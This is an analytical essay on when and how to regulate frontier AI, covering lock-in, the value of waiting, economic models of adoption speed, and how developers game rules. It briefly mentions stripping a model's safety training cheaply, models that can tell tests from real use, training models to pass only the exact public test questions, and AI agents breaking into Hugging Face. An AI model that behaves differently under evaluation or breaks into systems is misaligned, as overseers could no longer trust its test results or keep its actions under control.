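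A claim that an inferior technology is locked in would also have to explain why no company has made money by organizing a switch to the better one. If technology B is better in the long run, its owner can pay people to adopt it early and recover the money later. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that with 100 adopters in Arthur's example, B's owner could profitably spend up to 2,090 on these payments, while A's owner could spend up to 1,450.

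This test can become too strict. Liebowitz and Margolis treat the cost of getting everyone to agree as a cost like any other, so if a bad standard survives because agreement is expensive, they count it as efficient. But a government can sometimes coordinate people at lower cost than they can coordinate themselves. Drivers can't switch sides of the road one at a time, for example, but in 1967 Sweden moved all its traffic from left to right by law on a single morning. Petit and Schrepel (2023), in *Complexity-minded antitrust*, likewise object that economists who dismiss lock-in as a fable tacitly assume that intervention will cost more than it gains.

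The three degrees also leave out much of the case for regulating frontier AI, since they mostly concern people who choose a technology and then have to live with it. A government can protect third parties from harm caused by a model without showing that anyone is locked in.

### Candidate lock-ins in frontier AI

Nvidia's chips come closest to meeting David's three conditions. Since 2007 programmers have used CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips, to write software that does not run directly on rival hardware. CUDA's large number of users attracts more tools, and engineers who know it have to learn another system to switch.

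Even so, Google trains its Gemini models on chips of its own design, and Anthropic uses chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia. In October 2025 AMD, another chipmaker, agreed to let OpenAI acquire up to 160 million of its shares as OpenAI installed AMD chips. Liebowitz and Margolis would expect a company trying to catch up to make this kind of payment. Leaving Nvidia is possible but expensive, probably much more so for a small company than for a leading developer. Nobody has shown that users knowingly passed up a better system, so the third-degree claim is still unproven.

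The market for models is concentrated because few companies can afford to train one at the frontier, but the leading companies can still change. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that OpenAI's share of business spending on language models fell from 50 per cent in 2023 to 27 per cent in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12 to 40 per cent. Yet in Menlo's mid-2025 survey, only 11 per cent of the companies building on these models had switched supplier in the past year. Both can be true in a fast-growing market, because new spending can go to a different supplier while existing customers keep theirs. Market shares may therefore become much harder to shift once growth slows.

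Ramzanali and Lenhart are also concerned about the markets around the models. Developers rely on cloud infrastructure, and people reach AI through search engines, browsers and app stores that a few large companies control. Some of those companies are among Anthropic's largest investors, suppliers and customers. Governments can reverse this kind of concentration only slowly. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020 and won in August 2024. In September 2025 the judge declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser. By then generative AI had begun to challenge Google's position, and the judge wrote that its arrival had changed the course of the case.

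Dependence on a few models is also hard to reverse. A company that builds a product on one model writes instructions and tests to suit it, and has to redo some of that work if it switches to another. But most of the leading models are hosted, meaning they run on computers the developer controls. The developer can repair or withdraw a hosted model, and the government can order a suspension and later lift it, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic's newest models in 2026.

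Nobody can recall a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, once a developer has published them. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's permission. In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them publicly. When Italy blocked the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, the order could not stop people from running copies of the weights they had already downloaded. People with the weights can also remove a model's safeguards. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat with one graphics chip and less than $200.

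Releasing weights is therefore impossible to reverse, while the other candidates are only hard to reverse. The effects of a release may still fade. If another developer would have released an equally capable model six months later, the first release only gave people that capability six months early. A better model may also make the old one irrelevant, although people can make an old model more dangerous by connecting it to new tools. The benefits are irreversible too. For example, a hospital with its own copy of a model can keep using it if the developer raises its prices or goes bankrupt.

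The example rule could do the most good just before such a release. Suppose a developer publishes weights, and people later discover that the model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. If nobody could have known this beforehand, the release was a second-degree mistake. Required tests would make more of these mistakes avoidable, because they would reveal some dangers while the developer could still keep the weights private. If a legislature thought it too expensive to require every developer to act on test results, it could require this only of developers who plan to publish their weights.

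### How rules become hard to change

Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) found no empirical support for claims that private markets had locked in inferior choices, but added that less is known about choices outside markets. Results may be worse there, because a company that owns a better technology can pay people to adopt it, whereas nobody owns a better law and profits when a country passes it.

Nuclear power may be an example. In the 1950s, researchers studied dozens of reactor designs. By 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission accepted applications only for "proven reactor concepts", according to *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (Bryan and Teodoridis, 2024). Light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant, came to dominate worldwide, although people at the time did not consider them the most promising design for either efficiency or safety. If Bryan and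 Teodoridis are right about what people knew, this was probably a third-degree mistake, and regulators helped cause it. But the US Navy had given light-water reactors a lead before 1962 by choosing them for its submarines, so it is hard to tell how much the rule added to that lead.

AI laws can lock in their definitions in a similar way. The EU's original proposal for the AI Act ran to more than 100 pages without mentioning large language models, but lawmakers could still fix the omission because the proposal was not yet law. Once a law contains a compute threshold, companies plan their contracts, staffing and perhaps their training runs around it. They may then resist changing the threshold even if compute turns out to be a poor guide to danger.

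Rules also create businesses that depend on them. Illinois's independent auditors, and the organizations that California will soon start designating to verify AI risks, will train people and develop methods to suit the current rules. If a legislature later considers replacing audits with something better, the people who know most about audits will often be the ones who could lose work.

Large developers can also benefit from a rule. If compliance costs every company $10 million a year, that is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 10 per cent for one that earns $100 million. New York's cap on taxi licences, set in 1937, is an extreme case of a rule that gave people a reason to defend it. By 2014 a licence could sell for more than $1 million, so owners had a great deal to lose if the city lifted the cap.

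Companies can also try to shape a law before it exists. Ramzanali and Lenhart describe a draft bill that Anthropic shared privately with lawmakers and that later leaked. It would have overridden state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, and let developers pay the people who evaluate their models. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of it. If Congress passed a bill like this, later reformers would have to start from its terms.

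Ramzanali and Lenhart use the term "regulatory debt" for the problems that build up when a government relies on laws written for other purposes instead of passing laws suited to a new technology. The term comes from technical debt, the shortcuts programmers take to release software on time, which make each later feature more expensive to add.

American privacy law is one example of early choices locking in rules. In 1973 a federal advisory committee recommended a code that banned secret databases and let people see and correct their own records. Congress wrote those principles into law the next year, but only for federal agencies. It then dealt with companies one sector or scandal at a time. For instance, it protected video rental records in 1988 after a reporter obtained the rental history of a Supreme Court nominee. From the mid-1990s the Federal Trade Commission tried to fill the gaps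 with its general powers.

Ramzanali and Lenhart see the same habit in current proposals for AI. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested an industry body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American brokers. They reply that FINRA works only because it enforces nearly a century of securities law and because a government agency supervises it. They want Congress to create an expert agency for technology, with rules on safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection.

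The privacy example is a better candidate for third-degree path dependence than the keyboard, because Congress had a specific alternative available in 1973. Ramzanali and Lenhart would still have to show that a general privacy law would have worked better. Europe's 2018 privacy law gave people stronger rights over their data, but one team of economists estimated that it drove about a third of the apps out of Google's store.

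The debt metaphor also applies to the agency Ramzanali and Lenhart propose. Congress could give it the wrong powers or definitions, and its staff and the companies it regulates would then build their work around those mistakes. But Ramzanali and Lenhart accept that a programmer may reasonably release messy code when people need the product now, and a legislature may have equally good reasons to pass an imperfect AI law.

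A government can always reverse a rule, unlike a release of weights, but some rules are much easier to reverse than others. The old version of Circular A-4, which is only guidance, was restored within about 15 months of being replaced. Repealing a federal statute takes both chambers of Congress and usually the president's agreement.

People on both sides of the AI debate can therefore appeal to lock-in. Suppose a government can add one extra red ball to the urn. If it does so when there is one ball of each colour, red's expected final share rises from 50 to 67 per cent. If it waits until there are 50 of each, the share rises only to 50.5 per cent. Acting early has more than 30 times the effect, but the same is true of adding a blue ball. Similarly, a testing rule adopted early may shape the industry for years, whether the rule is good or bad. The government needs evidence about the harm and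 the remedy to know which kind of rule it has.

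## When to act: the cost of delay and the value of waiting

A government has the most influence over a technology when it knows least about it. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," and that once people see the need, change has become slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission in the early 1900s thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised on untarred roads. By the time people understood congestion and exhaust fumes, towns had grown up around the car.

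Collingridge advised people to prefer choices that are easy to correct and to keep looking for mistakes, since he did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem. His advice helps a government decide what kind of rule to write, but not whether to adopt one this year or in three years. That depends on how much harm the delay would do and what anyone would learn in the meantime.

### Harms that multiply

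Kolt and colleagues think delay often does far more harm than officials assume. They call this harm "multiplicative" because one failure in a closely connected system sets off others. They say the burden of acting early, for example by adding a safeguard after a worrying test, is often "linear and additive". They would therefore let officials tighten safety standards based on interim test results, without waiting for the final results or a study of the exact risk.

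Suppose, with made-up numbers, that AI-assisted attacks cause $10 million of damage a month and that the damage doubles every four months, reaching $80 million a month after a year. Suppose also that a rule costing $5 million a month would stop any further growth. A government that waits a year to adopt the rule saves $60 million in costs, but the damage then stays at $80 million a month instead of $10 million, an extra loss of $70 million every month.

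This result depends on the rule stopping the growth. If the rule instead prevented a quarter of the damage whenever it was in force, waiting a year would still be a mistake, but it would cost only a quarter of that year's damage, or about $100 million, and nothing afterwards. The example rule is probably closer to this second kind, because testing one model does little to slow the spread of attacks that use others.

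Growth also levels off eventually, as attackers run out of easy targets and defenders improve. The table therefore uses the standard S-shaped growth curve.

| Ceiling on monthly damage | Damage after 4 months | Damage after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20 million | $80 million |
| $1 billion | $20 million | $75 million |
| $100 million | $18 million | $47 million |
| $20 million | $13 million | $18 million |

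After four months the first three rows are nearly the same, so early figures are a poor guide to where growth will stop. Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated growth. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) points out that the International Energy Agency kept predicting that the growth of solar power would level off or reverse, while the industry grew by roughly 25 per cent a year. In September 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that Ebola could cause up to 1.4 million cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by January if nothing changed. The whole epidemic produced fewer than 30,000 reported cases. The emergency response accounts for part of the difference, but nobody can say exactly how much.

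Harm from AI also does not necessarily grow at the same rate as AI's abilities. By some measures those abilities have improved exponentially, but a model that can complete tasks that are twice as long need not cause twice the damage, especially if defenders use it too.

Kolt and colleagues are right that the cost of an extra safeguard is additive, but the loss from a long pause may not be. If the useful output of AI also doubled every four months, a one-year pause would leave people with an eighth of the output they would otherwise have had at every later date until growth levelled off.

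### Precaution and its limits

Joseph Norman, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Nassim Nicholas Taleb made a similar argument about a real epidemic. In a note in January 2020, when the new coronavirus had about 2,000 confirmed cases, they urged governments to cut travel at once. They thought early estimates of how fast the virus spread were probably too low. They also thought the harm from letting it spread had no limit, unlike the harm from restricting travel.

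If a society runs a 1 per cent chance each year of a loss from which it cannot recover, its chance of lasting a century is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. A risk that looks acceptable once may therefore be too high to take every year.

Officials in an epidemic at least know that they need to reduce contacts between people. If each infected person infects two others, reducing contacts by more than half makes the outbreak shrink, and a smaller reduction only slows it. AI resembles an epidemic most closely where something gets copied, such as malicious software, stolen model weights, or a flaw in a model that thousands of products use. The comparison is weaker for job losses or for a lone novice planning a single attack.

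Arguments of this kind rely on the precautionary principle, which has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, which governments adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The strong form requires anyone who wants to do something risky to prove first that it is safe.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. A regulator who blocks a drug until its maker proves it safe protects some patients from side effects but leaves others to die of the disease. The strong form would forbid both releasing an AI model that might help someone make a pathogen and withholding one that might help someone make a vaccine. Sunstein thought people overlook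 this because they notice only one of the risks, usually the more vivid one.

Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb can reply that they apply the precautionary principle only to harms that could spread through a whole system and ruin it. Most harms don't qualify, so the principle doesn't forbid everything. Kolt and colleagues limit it similarly, by asking how quickly a risk would spread and how closely the AI system is connected to others. Sunstein accepts special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody knows, provided that regulators count what the precautions cost.

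His objection returns if both courses of action could end in ruin, and Winter and Bullock think AI may be such a case. Powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, and restrictions in democracies would not stop research in authoritarian states. They prefer instead the rule of thumb that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long term. This is true of technologies as a group, but it doesn't help anyone recognize the exceptions, which precaution is meant for.

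### What waiting is worth

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that people should be more reluctant to make a choice they cannot undo if they expect to learn more later. They were writing about decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness, but the same reasoning applies to decisions about an AI model.

Suppose that releasing a model brings benefits of 10 in each of two periods. The model also has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous, in which case releasing it at any time causes an irreversible loss of 80.

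| Choice | Result if safe (80 per cent) | Result if dangerous (20 per cent) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 20 | −60 | 4 |
| **Wait one period, learn the truth, release only if safe** | **10** | **0** | **8** |
| Wait one period, learn nothing, release anyway | 10 | −70 | −6 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting to learn the truth is worth 8, releasing the model now is worth 4, and never releasing it is worth 0. A cost-benefit analysis that compared only the last two options would approve the release, even though waiting is better. If waiting teaches nothing, the best choice after the first period is not to release the model. Waiting is then worth 0, so releasing it immediately is better.

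More generally, let *b* be the benefit in each period, *p* the probability of danger and *L* the loss. Waiting to learn the truth is better than releasing now if

(1 − *p*) × *b* > 2*b* − *p* × *L*

With these numbers, waiting is better for any loss above 60, but releasing now has a positive expected value for any loss below 100. The ordinary comparison therefore favours release for losses between 60 and 100, even though waiting would be better.

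Real tests are imperfect. Suppose a test never fails a safe model but catches only a share *d* of dangerous ones. Waiting for the result is then worth 8 − 14 × (1 − *d*), which exceeds the 4 expected from immediate release only if *d* is above about 71 per cent. If the test caught half of the dangerous models, waiting would be worth 1, so releasing at once would be better for the developer. Waiting is also worth more when the test is quicker. With a perfect test that took only a tenth of the first period, it would be worth 0.8 × 19, or 15.2. The case for the example rule is therefore much stronger if its tests are quick and reliable.

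Waiting can also be worthwhile without any learning, if it gives researchers time to make the model safer. In the example, releasing in the second period would be worth more than releasing now only if they reduced the chance of danger from 20 per cent to below 7.5 per cent.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) proposes that a regulator first decide whether a developer may release an AI system immediately or must test it under controlled conditions, for instance with a limited group of users. After the trial, the regulator either allows a public release or has the system withdrawn. In the paper's model, this works better than a tax on expected harm because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe what each one believes. The policy relies on the trial doing no irreversible damage.

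The same arithmetic applies to a law that is hard to repeal. Suppose a law brings benefits of 10 in each of two periods but has a 20 per cent chance of locking in a mistake that causes harm of 80. If the legislature will soon learn whether the law is a mistake, it should wait. But if it can repeal the law after one period, before the harm occurs, passing the law now is worth 10 + 0.8 × 10 = 18.

Laws that prevent regulation can be just as hard to undo. In 2025 Congress considered barring states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the measure 99 to 1. Winter and Bullock point out that only 27 bills became law in 2023, so Congress would have been unlikely to reverse the ban once passed. They want Congress to override state laws only after deciding what the federal rule should be.

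Option value is therefore a reason to delay whichever step is harder to undo, which is sometimes the law and sometimes the release. Postponing a rule does not postpone any releases, because developers remain free to take the step in the first row of the table. They may have good commercial reasons to take it even when waiting would be better for everyone else.

### Economic models of the right speed

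These examples have one decision and two periods. Economists have built more general models of how fast a society should adopt a promising but risky technology.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy with many sectors. Each can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, in which case it causes damage in proportion to its power and some of the sectors using it cannot switch back. As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that there will not be one. If μ₀ is the initial probability that the technology is harmful and λ is the rate at which a harmful technology would cause the disaster, the probability after *t* quiet years is

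μ₀e^(−λ*t*) ÷ (1 − μ₀ + μ₀e^(−λ*t*))

If λ is 10 per cent a year, it falls from 20 per cent to 14 per cent after four years and 8 per cent after ten.

In this model, society should adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage. Adoption should usually speed up only once people are fairly sure the technology is safe. Without intervention, companies adopt it too fast because they bear only part of the damage. A government can correct this completely by setting a separate tax for each sector. If it cannot set separate taxes, it can still help by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

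Acemoglu and Lensman find that a faster-growing technology may call for slower adoption if the damage from a disaster would be large. For example, using made-up numbers, a sector produces 1 a year with the old technology and 1.5 with the new one. After a disaster, the new technology would cause damage of 3 a year, so a sector that could not switch back would net −1.5 a year instead of the 1 it would produce with the old technology.

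To compare present and future amounts, the calculation discounts the future at 6 per cent a year. If the old technology grows by 2 per cent a year, its lost output is worth 1 ÷ (0.06 − 0.02) = 25. If the new technology grows by 3 per cent, the net damage grows with it and amounts to 1.5 ÷ (0.06 − 0.03) = 50, for a total loss of 75. Suppose the chance that a disaster happens this year and traps the sector is 0.5 per cent. The expected loss is then 0.375, which is less than the 0.5 the sector gains by switching, so it should switch. If the new technology grows by 5 per cent, the net damage is worth 150 and the expected loss is 0.875, so the sector should wait. (In the early years the effect can go the other way, because faster growth also increases the gain from switching.)

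The case for going slowly would weaken or reverse under different assumptions. If every sector could switch back, the expected loss in this calculation would be zero. If people could learn about the dangers only by using the technology, they would learn nothing by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn at the same rate however many sectors adopt it, which they call a reasonable simplification because people can recognize many misuses before a technology is widespread. Their model also has no rival country that adopts the technology anyway. But the case for going slowly could also be stronger than the model implies, because the model treats the risk as fixed. Each new generation of AI models may bring dangers that could not have shown up in earlier years without harm. If so, people should gain confidence more slowly than the formula implies.

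*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) models a regulator who cannot tell what a developer will learn about a technology's dangers while developing it, or how soon. In the model, development is irreversible, and the developer always wants to go at least as far as the public would. The aim is to find the policy with the best worst-case result.

They first show how badly a regulator can do by leaving the developer alone. Suppose the developer gains 1 for each unit of development if the technology is safe and loses 1 if it is harmful. The public gains and loses the same amounts, but also loses an extra 0.01 times the square of the number of units if the technology is harmful. If there is a 51 per cent chance that the technology is safe, the developer expects to gain 2 from 100 units and will want to continue, while the public expects to lose 47. A tax on each unit would make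 the developer wait until it was more confident, but it could then still continue without limit.

The best policy in their model is a one-off fee, no further tax, and a hard limit on development. Below the limit, a developer who receives bad news can stop, and the public would want it to. The limit protects the public from a developer who is slightly too optimistic. If the regulator learns too, it should raise or lower the limit as its own confidence changes, which gives it a reason to employ experts.

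A more flexible policy might work better if the regulator had a good idea of what developers were learning, or could make them pay in full for any harm, although no company can pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns. A hard limit also has to apply to something officials can measure. Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest the number of operations in training, so their limit would share the weaknesses of compute thresholds.

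*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), a later paper by the same two economists, adds the possibility of learning by waiting. It recommends limiting how far a developer may scale up a technology in a given time, with the regulator adjusting the limit as evidence arrives. Under this limit, people still learn from using the technology and can still stop if bad news comes later. Among policies with an equally good worst case, it is also the only one that the regulator would have no reason to abandon halfway through.

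They also think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems now seems premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and continued scaling has taught people a great deal. The second reason is better, because the absence of harm so far does not show that the risk was worth taking. In the table above, releasing the model immediately is a worse choice than waiting for the truth, yet it would turn out well four times out of five. The paper also appeared in June 2026, a month before AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

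Governments can't use any of these models to work out how fast AI should develop, because nobody knows the probabilities or the size of the damage. The models are more useful for identifying which facts would change the answer, above all whether people can undo a mistake and whether they learn by waiting or only by using the technology.

### Building capacity first

Winter and Bullock propose a way to keep options open without slowing AI down, which they call radical optionality. Governments would postpone substantive limits on AI but immediately start acquiring the information, staff and legal powers they would need to regulate well later.

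The argument has four assumptions. Within ten years, AI could change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Its abilities, its risks and the best way to manage them are profoundly uncertain. Because AI has such military importance, it will eventually need some government oversight. Building the capacity for that oversight takes years.

The last assumption is the main reason they want to start now. If a government needs two years to build a competent agency and a harm doubles every four months, the harm grows 64-fold in the meantime. The argument should also appeal to people who dislike regulation, because a government caught unprepared may overreact or regulate badly.

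Winter and Bullock say their proposals would place only "negligible burdens" on AI companies. The table shows some of the main proposals and the burden each could place on a developer.

| Proposal | What the government gains | Possible cost to developers |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential reports to a federal agency | Test results and details of security | Low if the developer already runs the tests |
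| Published safety policies | Scrutiny by outside experts | Low, unless they reveal trade secrets |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Warnings that a company might not pass on | Some weak lawsuits and perhaps stolen secrets |
| Independent audits | A check on whether developers follow their own policies | Staff time and access to confidential material |
| A larger government testing institute | Its own evidence about new models | Possible delays, and competition for scarce experts |

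The claim is most convincing for reporting. The Biden administration proposed a rule that would have required developers of the most advanced models to report their safety test results and security measures. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The companies did not object to the basic idea, though OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to what they had to report and how often. This is fair evidence that large developers could tolerate the rule. However, reporting is easy only for companies that have already done the tests, and governments most need to hear from those that haven't.

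"Negligible" is too strong for audits, which Winter and Bullock concede are "not quite as light-touch" as reports. Government testing before release could be more burdensome still. If a model would otherwise have led the market for six months, a 30-day delay would take away about a sixth of the developer's lead, unless its rivals faced the same delay. These burdens are still much smaller than requiring a developer to obtain a licence before training a model.

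Winter and Bullock are far less worried about public money. They want governments to spend "an almost unlimited amount", because even a 5 per cent chance of making the arrival of transformative AI go better would repay the cost many times over. But a 5 per cent chance of making it go worse would matter just as much, so this reasoning cannot justify a measure until someone has compared the two chances. Good safety researchers are also scarce, and if a government hires 50 of the best, some will leave the developers' own safety teams. This is not yet a strong objection, because current spending is so low. Even Britain, whose AI Security Institute has roughly ten times the funding of its American counterpart, spends much less than Winter and Bullock think rational.

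### Whether new powers stay unused

Winter and Bullock take seriously the worry that a government with new powers will look for reasons to use them. They reply that most of their proposals provide information rather than control, and that elected politicians should supervise the agencies. They deliberately left out wider emergency powers.

American experience justifies some of the worry. The Biden administration based its reporting rule on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to secure supplies for the Korean War. In 2025 President Trump used a 1977 economic emergency law to impose tariffs, which no president had done before, and courts ruled that the law did not authorize them. Winter and Bullock describe a dispute in which the Department of War appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract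 negotiation. They add that people might want the government to take the same steps in a real emergency.

Emergency powers do sometimes go unused until the kind of emergency they were made for. In 1932 Congress allowed the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, to lend to businesses other than banks in "unusual and exigent circumstances". The Federal Reserve made no such loans from 1936 until the financial crisis of 2008, when it lent on a huge scale. Congress narrowed the power in 2010. But the Federal Reserve had experienced staff, some independence from the president, and legal limits on when it could lend, and a new AI agency might not have any of these.

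The power to collect information is harder to abuse than the power to shut down a model, but an official can still bury a disfavoured company in requests or leak what it reports. A legislature can reduce this risk by specifying what the agency may ask for, who may see the answers and when the power expires. Narayanan and Kapoor, who put more weight on society's resilience to AI harms, would also worry about powers that concentrate control of AI in a few hands.

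The opposite danger is that a government builds the capacity to intervene and never uses it. More information helps only if someone has the authority and the will to act on it. Winter and Bullock would regulate "when and if it becomes clear" that regulation is needed, but a developer and a safety researcher may never agree that it is clear. Kolt and colleagues would expect clarity to come too late for harms that spread quickly.

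Postponing every limit can also close off options. Winter and Bullock want developers to protect model weights from theft, because a government cannot control a model that a foreign power has already copied. Publishing the weights cannot be undone either. A government that wants to keep its options open therefore has a reason to block publication, at least temporarily, when required tests find a serious danger, although it would have to accept that some of the models it holds back will turn out to be safe.

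## How developers, users and rivals respond to a rule

The estimate that the example rule would prevent about 26 per cent of the harm assumed that developers, users and rivals would not change their behaviour. They probably will, because a rule gives them a new burden and a reason to reduce it. Some responses help. After governments agreed in 1987 to cut CFC production, chemical companies developed substitutes faster than most people had expected. Other responses comply with the law but leave the harm unchanged or move it elsewhere.

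### From paper compliance to changed competition

The easiest response is to follow a rule's wording but not its purpose. A developer could run easy tests, or give its testers only two days, and still satisfy the example rule. A company can also go further and cheat. Between 2009 and 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and switched the pollution controls fully on only during those tests. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. An AI developer might get a similarly misleading result unintentionally, since some models can already distinguish tests from ordinary use.

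A company can also redesign its product to fall just below a legal limit. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded set levels of both processing power and communication speed. About a month later Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with the communication speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. Officials changed the limits a year later, but by then Chinese companies had bought large numbers of the A800 and the more powerful H800. Under the example rule, a developer could stop training just short of the compute threshold and make up for the shortfall with more computation afterwards. If an unusual number of models were just below the threshold, officials would have good reason to suspect that developers were doing this.

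Some companies respond to a rule by moving the regulated activity abroad. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* explains that many Chinese developers responded to the chip controls by renting computing power from foreign data centres, especially in South-East Asia. Training a model abroad doesn't exempt a developer from the EU's AI Act, which covers any general-purpose model that a company puts on the EU market. But a developer can keep a product out of that market, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld a version of its Llama model that could process images, citing unpredictable regulation.

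A developer can also shift risk to its customers by selling a model that has passed its tests, leaving them to connect it to tools that make it dangerous, and writing a contract that holds them responsible. Attackers who can't get help from one model can try another, so withholding the best model prevents only the harm they couldn't cause with the next best one.

Finally, a rule can change who wins customers. If a careful developer spends two months on thorough tests and its rival spends two days on superficial ones, the rival launches first. The rule could then increase the market share of the less careful company.

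These responses can greatly change the estimate. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that one dangerous model in five escapes the rule by staying below the threshold. Suppose also that all other developers, including those who used to test voluntarily, use a cheap standard test that detects 60 per cent of dangerous models instead of 80. The rule then prevents 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 31 per cent, of the harm. Voluntary testing alone would have prevented about 26 per cent, so the rule adds only 5 percentage points. If the standard test detected 50 per cent, the rule would add nothing.

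### The Lucas critique and Goodhart's law

The American economist Robert Lucas described the general problem in 1976. Forecasters use data from an old policy to estimate how people behave, then assume people will behave the same way under a new one. But the new policy may itself change their behavior.

Inflation is the standard example. Suppose that

unemployment rate = 5 − 0.5 × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

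with everything in per cent. If people expect inflation of 2 per cent and the government raises it to 6, unemployment falls from 5 to 3 per cent. A forecaster might conclude that inflation reduces unemployment. But once people expect 6 per cent, they set wages and prices accordingly, unemployment returns to 5 per cent, and the country still has higher inflation.

Lucas wanted economists to predict the effects of policy by modeling people's aims and the limits they face, which a new policy is less likely to change than their behavior. For the example rule, this means asking what a developer gains from a thorough test and loses from a delay, rather than looking only at how developers test their models today.

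In 1975 Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, observed that statistical relationships tend to break down once officials rely on them to steer the economy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave this idea, known as Goodhart's law, its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

A model's score on a safety test depends partly on how safe the model is and partly on how much the developer has worked to raise the score itself. Developers have less reason to work on the score before a rule exists, so it is more informative then. Once a release depends on the score, they will either make the model safer or raise the score directly, whichever is easier. For example, they could train the model to refuse the exact questions in a public test while it still answers similar ones. Compute thresholds have the same weakness. Strathern's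 claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target is a little exaggerated, though. School exams still reveal something about students who have crammed for them, especially when the examiners keep the questions secret and change them every year.

### Does regulation just move the harm?

Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that risk-based AI regulation displaces harm instead of eliminating it. Risk-based laws sort AI systems by risk and impose heavier duties on the riskier ones. Paz thinks these laws assume that officials can list the harms in advance, that causes will keep having the same effects, and that the law won't change the system it regulates. All three assumptions fail for AI because companies, users and institutions adapt.

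His main example is a law that requires bias audits for high-risk uses such as hiring. A company replaces its single hiring system with a filter, a recommendation system and a human reviewer who relies on what the software passes on. Each part falls below the law's threshold and the regulator sees excellent compliance, but together the parts still discriminate. Smaller companies that cannot afford this arrangement leave the market.

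A developer could split a hiring system into stages that each pass a bias audit even though the whole system would fail. If women pass each of three stages at 90 per cent of the men's rate, they pass all three at only 73 per cent of it. American guidelines generally treat a ratio below 80 per cent as evidence of discrimination, so an auditor who checked each stage separately would miss the problem, but one who checked the overall result would find it. The AI Act also partly covers this tactic, because it lists software that filters job applications as high-risk in its own right, although it exempts some narrow preparatory tasks. Nobody can yet see how well this works, since the duties for these high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027.

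Paz's argument is conceptual. He writes that the pattern has been "repeatedly observed" but gives no measurements or real cases. Studies of crime prevention have measured displacement, such as burglars moving to the next street when locks and lighting improve, and found less than critics often predicted. In 2009 the criminologists Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations and found displacement in about a quarter of their observations. In a similar share, crime fell in the neighbouring area too. Displacement may be more common in AI, because switching to another model takes less effort than finding another street, but a government should measure it rather than assume it.

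### The GDPR and the missing apps

The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect on 25 May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracks 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps left the store each quarter before the law, but 600,000 left in the quarter when it took effect. The total number of apps fell by about a third in 2018, and 47 per cent fewer new apps appeared each quarter after the law than before.

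Janßen and colleagues compared the app store after the GDPR with the same store before it. They would have preferred a comparison with places the law had not affected, but could not find any. In the year after the law took effect, 42 per cent of apps from EU developers left the store. The figures for developers in Israel, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and Taiwan ranged from 38 to 50 per cent. The GDPR may have affected developers everywhere, since it covers anyone who handles the data of people in the EU, or something else may have caused the apps to leave.

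Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, think Google's own policies helped shrink its app store around the time the GDPR took effect. Google announced in December 2017 that it would require apps to meet newer technical standards, then removed large numbers of outdated ones. On one day, almost two months before the GDPR took effect, the number of apps in the store fell by more than 116,000. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, lost only about a tenth of its apps after the GDPR, not much more than it had lost before. The Irish Times also reported that Google said it removed 66 per cent more malicious apps in 2018.

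Janßen and colleagues have some evidence that the law was responsible. Within a quarter, 30 per cent of apps that asked for access to sensitive data left, compared with 16 per cent of other apps. However, Google had been acting against apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy, and this could also explain the difference.

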